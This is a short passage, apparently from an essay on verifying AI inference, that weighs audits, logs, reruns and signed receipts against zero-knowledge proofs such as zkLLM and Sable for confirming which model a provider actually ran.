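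But audits depend on access. A provider with secret weights won't let customers rerun its model, and rival governments won't let each other's inspectors read their training code. A customer's own log also can't expose a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model. In these cases, a zero-knowledge proof can provide assurance that neither a log nor a rerun can. The overhead of these proofs is also falling quickly, as comparing zkLLM with Sable shows.

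For most clients, receipts signed by outside services, a well-designed acceptance condition and occasional reruns would catch more problems per dollar than proving every reply. Proofs make more sense when the weights are secret and one false answer could cost far more than a few hours of GPU time.
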